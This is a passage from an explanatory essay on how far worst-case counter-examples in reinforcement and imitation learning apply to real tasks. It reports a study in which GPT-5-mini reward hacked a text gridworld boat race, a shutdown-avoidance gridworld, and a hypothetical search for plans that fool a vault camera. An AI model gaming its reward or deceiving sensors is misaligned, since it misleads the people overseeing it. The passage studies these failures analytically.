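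Something in the larger systems seems to compensate. Van Hasselt and colleagues show that if the learner can adjust a second number, u, so that its estimates are w(1 + u) and w(2 + u), the estimates first rise sharply and then return to zero, much as they did in the games. This only hints at an explanation, because the extra parameter helps here but larger networks produced impossible estimates more often.

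Later work explained some of the gap, but the warning still applies. *Towards Characterizing Divergence in Deep Q-Learning* (Achiam, Knight and Abbeel, 2019) analysed when an update brings different sets of estimates closer together, and used the analysis to design an algorithm that was stable on simulated control tasks without a target network. *Learning to Play* (2026) describes how DQN's early success led researchers to study when learning converges despite the triad. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still warns that guarantees for tables of values do not automatically apply to neural networks.

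### Worst-case bounds and 155 tasks

A difficulty can also be real but rare among the tasks people care about. For reinforcement learning with random exploration, the worst case is an episode in which only one sequence of actions earns a reward. With A actions and H steps there are Aᴴ sequences, and a learner may have to try about half of them. For the first 50 steps of the Atari game Freeway, which has three actions, the worst case is about 10²⁵ steps of play, but two common algorithms, PPO and DQN, each need fewer than 1.5 million.

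In *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023) compared theoretical bounds with actual results on 155 tasks from three collections of games and puzzles. They used deterministic versions of the tasks and calculated the bounds exactly by listing every state and transition, with tens of millions of states for some tasks. They then ran PPO and DQN on each task for five million steps.

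The worst-case bound predicted the results poorly. Among the tasks that PPO solved, the rank correlation between the bound and the number of steps PPO needed was 0.24, where 1 would mean that the bound put the tasks in exactly the right order. With the best possible cut-off, the bound correctly predicted whether PPO would succeed for 63% of the tasks. Always predicting success would have been right for 61%, since PPO solved 95 of the 155 tasks. The bound depends only on the number of actions and the horizon, so it is the same for an easy game and a hard one if they match on both.

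A different property was much more informative about whether PPO would solve a task. Suppose a player tries each available action many times, playing at random for the rest of the episode after each try, and then chooses the action with the highest average total reward. Doing this at every step gives the best possible policy in 104 of the tasks. PPO solved 80 of those (77%), but only 15 of the other 51 (29%).

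Laidlaw and colleagues turned this idea into a measure called the effective horizon. Roughly, it is how many steps ahead a player must search exhaustively before random play becomes a good enough guide. A bound based on it had a correlation of 0.81 with PPO's results and correctly predicted success or failure 86% of the time. In the Freeway example, the effective horizon is at most 10.2, compared with an actual horizon of 50.

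In a follow-up, *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments*, Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues (2023) added randomness by giving each step a 25% probability of repeating the previous action. A simple algorithm based on the same idea found the best policy in 85% of the tasks where both PPO and DQN did, and in none of the tasks where both failed.

The worst case describes a real obstacle, because deep reinforcement learning rarely works when the effective horizon is long. Most of the tasks don't have this obstacle, but the tasks may not be representative of real work. People designed the games to be playable, and Laidlaw and colleagues could include only tasks small enough to write out in full.

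A reviewer of the 2020 paper by Rajaraman and colleagues raised a similar objection to worst cases in imitation learning. The reviewer argued that one can always find a state the expert never visited in a large state space, so the lower bound may mean little in practice. The reviewer asked for results about changes in the states that are likely to occur.

The objection is partly right. No two images from a robot's camera are exactly alike, so if each image counted as a separate state, the robot would always have to guess. In practice, networks treat similar images alike. That doesn't help in the quiz, because a separate coin flip decides each answer.

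When states do repeat, we can use the recordings to estimate how common the quiz's difficulty is. By a rule that Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed, the probability that the next observation will be new is roughly the share of past observations that occurred exactly once. In the quiz with 1,000 recordings, an average of 3.68 rare questions appear exactly once at any step. Dividing by 1,000 gives 0.00368, which matches the directly calculated probability of meeting a missing question. If this share is much lower in a real dataset, the quiz exaggerates the danger there.

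### Settings chosen after the problem

A lower bound for every learner assumes that an opponent chooses the MDP after the learner has chosen a method. Engineers often work in the opposite order, starting with a task and adjusting the method until it works. A dispute about Adam, a popular algorithm for training neural networks, shows how much the order matters.

Adam moves each parameter against the slope of the loss, but it first divides the slope by the square root of a running average of past squared slopes. At each step, the old average gets a weight of β₂ and the newest squared slope gets 1 − β₂. In *On the Convergence of Adam and Beyond*, Reddi, Kale and Kumar (2018) constructed a problem with one parameter, x, which must stay between −1 and 1. In one version, the slope is 3 on every third step and −1 on the other two. The slopes add up to 1 over three steps, so x should move down to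 −1.

With β₂ = 0.1 and no momentum, Adam moves x the wrong way. The large slope raises the average at once, which shrinks the step it causes. The average has mostly fallen by the time the small slopes arrive. In units of Adam's step size, x moves down by 1.05 and then up by 0.76 and 0.97. It ends up near +1, the worst possible value.

With the common setting of β₂ = 0.999, the average hardly changes from step to step, and Adam solves this problem. But it fails on another problem, in which the slope is 15,000 once every 10,000 steps and −1 the rest of the time. In each cycle, x moves down by about 32 units and up by about 600. Reddi and colleagues proved that such a problem exists for every fixed choice of settings in the usual range.

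Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Adam Can Converge Without Any Modification on Update Rules*, pointed out that people usually choose the settings after they know the problem. They proved that for a given problem, under standard conditions, Adam gets close to a point where the slope is zero if β₂ is large enough for that problem. The two results are compatible:

- ∀ settings ∃ problem: Adam fails.
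- ∀ problems ∃ settings: Adam succeeds, up to a small error.

The order of choices can change during a product's life. Engineers developing a household robot can keep changing the network and collecting recordings until it works in their test kitchens. After the sale, customers choose the kitchens, and the engineers may no longer be able to change the policy. The theorem in which the opponent chooses last then describes the situation better, although customers don't pick their kitchens to make robots fail.

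### Easy for people, hard for a model

People who design small examples usually judge simplicity by what is easy for them. Leike and colleagues found that gridworlds were harder for their programs than one might expect, because random moves explore a grid inefficiently. The programs needed a lot of tuning before they could even collect the visible reward.

Language models have other problems. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, converted the gridworlds to text and tested four models released in 2025. They told the models which symbol was the agent and which moves it could make, but not the objective. Some of the results were those the gridworlds were designed to show. In a boat race where the agent should complete laps, GPT-5-mini kept stepping on and off the same tile to collect its reward. Its hidden score was 12.7, while a version of Qwen3 that completed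 laps scored 48.4.

Other results had unrelated causes. One gridworld tests whether an agent can cope with a change in the lava's position. In one episode, GPT-5-mini died because it misread its own position on the text map as being in line with a gap. A program that receives its coordinates as numbers might not make this mistake.

A good score can be just as misleading. In the gridworld that tests whether an agent avoids being switched off, the same version of Qwen3 scored close to the maximum. Its reasoning showed that it had mistaken the shutdown tile for an object to collect. After the tile stopped it, the model concluded that it must have picked the object up.

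The models did poorly in the boat race partly because they did not know the task. When Çağatan and Zhao told a weaker version of Qwen3 to complete laps, its hidden score rose from −9.1 to 22.0. Realistic tasks may reduce this problem, because people normally tell a model what they want. Training smaller models on the visible reward raised that reward but did not improve the hidden score, and sometimes lowered it.

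A model may also fail an easy test on one try and pass it on another. Çağatan and Zhao describe a second episode in which GPT-5-mini went around the lava and reached the goal. One can calculate the average loss in a counter-example MDP, but a model's mistake in a gridworld may not recur. Before drawing conclusions about harder tasks, an experimenter needs to know how often the mistake happens and what causes it.

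### When is it fair to exclude a case?

Someone who defends a method against a counter-example can always reply that real tasks are different. The philosopher Imre Lakatos examined this kind of reply in *Proofs and Refutations*, a dialogue about a formula for polyhedra, which are solids with flat faces:

corners − edges + faces = 2

For a cube, the number of vertices minus edges plus faces is 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. But for a cube with a smaller cube-shaped hollow inside, it is 16 − 24 + 12 = 4. One can save the formula by declaring that the hollow cube doesn't count as a polyhedron, which Lakatos called monster-barring. A better response is to find the step of the proof that fails. The proof removes one face and stretches the rest of the surface flat, which is impossible for the hollow cube because its inner and outer surfaces are separate. The theorem can then require that the surface can be flattened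 this way, which one can check for a new solid before counting anything.

The reply that real tasks have no dead ends like the one in the quiz can be a testable claim or just a way to protect imitation from counter-examples. If its defender decides which tasks are real only after seeing where imitation fails, no example could count against imitation. Recoverability avoids this problem because one can estimate it without training the learner, for instance by making a wrong move on purpose and letting the expert take over. The proof for interactive learners also uses this condition, and their guaranteed regret falls as mistakes become easier to recover from. Recoverability doesn't improve the worst-case rate for learners restricted to recordings, such as plain behaviour cloning, so it is unlikely to have been invented only to protect that method.

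Foster and colleagues' explanation is that longer tasks may need more complex experts. It is most convincing when researchers can measure an expert's complexity before they see the regret.

In *My research methodology*, Christiano asks for something similar. When a story about how a method fails contradicts a clear assumption about reality, the researcher should state the assumption and explain why it excuses the failure. One of Christiano's own stories, about an AI system that predicts the world by simulating low-level physics in detail, turned out to be impossible because the computer would have to simulate itself. But the difficulty returned in a version where the system only uses concepts unfamiliar to people. Excluding the first version was correct but did not save the method, because the impossible detail did not cause the failure.

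### When rare failures matter

People who need a guarantee can accept the evidence about typical cases and still care about the worst case. A failure that occurs once in a million episodes will occur about 1,000 times in a billion. That is acceptable if each failure wastes a few seconds, but average performance is irrelevant if each one kills someone.

Search can also make a rare failure likely. Suppose that one plan in a million makes the camera in the vault show a safe diamond after a theft, and that these plans look better on video than any other plan. A system that considers 1,000 random plans has a 0.1% chance of finding one. A system that considers ten million has a more than 99.99% chance, and it will choose a plan of this kind because such plans look best. A human attacker who tries many ways to fool a robot has a similar effect.

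MIRI's article describes how Bird and Layzell used a genetic algorithm in 2002 to design a circuit that produces an oscillating signal. The algorithm repeatedly varied and selected designs, and one of them unexpectedly used the circuit board's tracks as a radio antenna and amplified a signal from a nearby computer. Soares points out that tests on a simulated board would have missed this if the simulation did not include radio signals. Tests in a small environment can therefore miss failures as well as reveal them, and Leike and colleagues warn that passing their tests doesn't prove an agent safe.

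Christiano and colleagues have another reason to study cases that may never arise. They fear that a method that works for AI systems at about human level could break down soon afterwards, with little warning and too little time to find another. If so, good results on current systems are weak evidence about the systems that worry them most.

If we demand a method that succeeds in every conceivable case, we may never find one. In *My research methodology*, Christiano estimated the chance of finding an alignment strategy with no plausible story of failure at 25–50%. If a cheap method produces a robot vacuum cleaner that gets stuck under a sofa only twice a year, rejecting it to search for a method that never fails would be a mistake.

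### Questions to ask about a particular counter-example

More benchmark results won't necessarily show whether a small example applies to a real task. In *Benchmarking is Limited in Reinforcement Learning Research*, Jordan, White and colleagues (2024) compared eight algorithms on 14 standard environments. When the environments were weighted equally, the usual estimates of uncertainty became reliable only at around 100 runs per algorithm in each environment. Highly cited papers often report five or fewer. They also point out that a benchmark can show that an algorithm worked well but not why, and they recommend adding controlled experiments that test how it works.

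Suppose that a company has cloned a warehouse robot from recordings of a human operator. The operator could see into every bin through ceiling cameras, but the robot has only a camera on its arm. An engineer wonders whether the robot will get stuck like the learner in the two-button game. These questions would help:

- **Does the operator's extra information matter?** The engineer can train a second policy that also receives the ceiling images. If it stops reaching into the wrong bin again and again, the missing information is probably the cause. If both policies do it, the cause is more likely to be something else, such as a poor gripper.
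- **Do the recordings include failed attempts?** A human operator sometimes reaches into the wrong bin and then tries another, which breaks the game's tie. The robot may still get stuck if its own sensors are wrong more often than the operator is.
- **How often does the situation arise?** If the arm camera shows the right bin in 199 out of 200 picks, even a robot that always gets stuck in the remaining case fails in only 0.5% of picks.
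- **What does the warehouse offer that the game leaves out?** The robot might see that a bin is empty, or a label might reveal the contents. The engineer can cover the labels in a simulation and check whether the failure appears.
- **Is this the kind of learner that the game refutes?** The game is no objection if the operator also corrects the robot while it works, as in DAgger. If the robot's network is simply too small to copy the operator, the engineer needs a different example.
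- **Who can still change something?** If the company can add recordings after it sees the robot get stuck, a failure in the first month may not matter much. If it sells the robot to warehouses it has never seen and can't update it, the worst case deserves more weight.
- **What does a failure cost, and does anything search for it?** A second reach into the wrong bin costs a few seconds. But suppose the robot considers 10,000 possible grasps and picks the one with the highest predicted chance of success. It will then tend to pick grasps for which the prediction is too optimistic, so the engineer should test the grasps it actually selects rather than a random sample.
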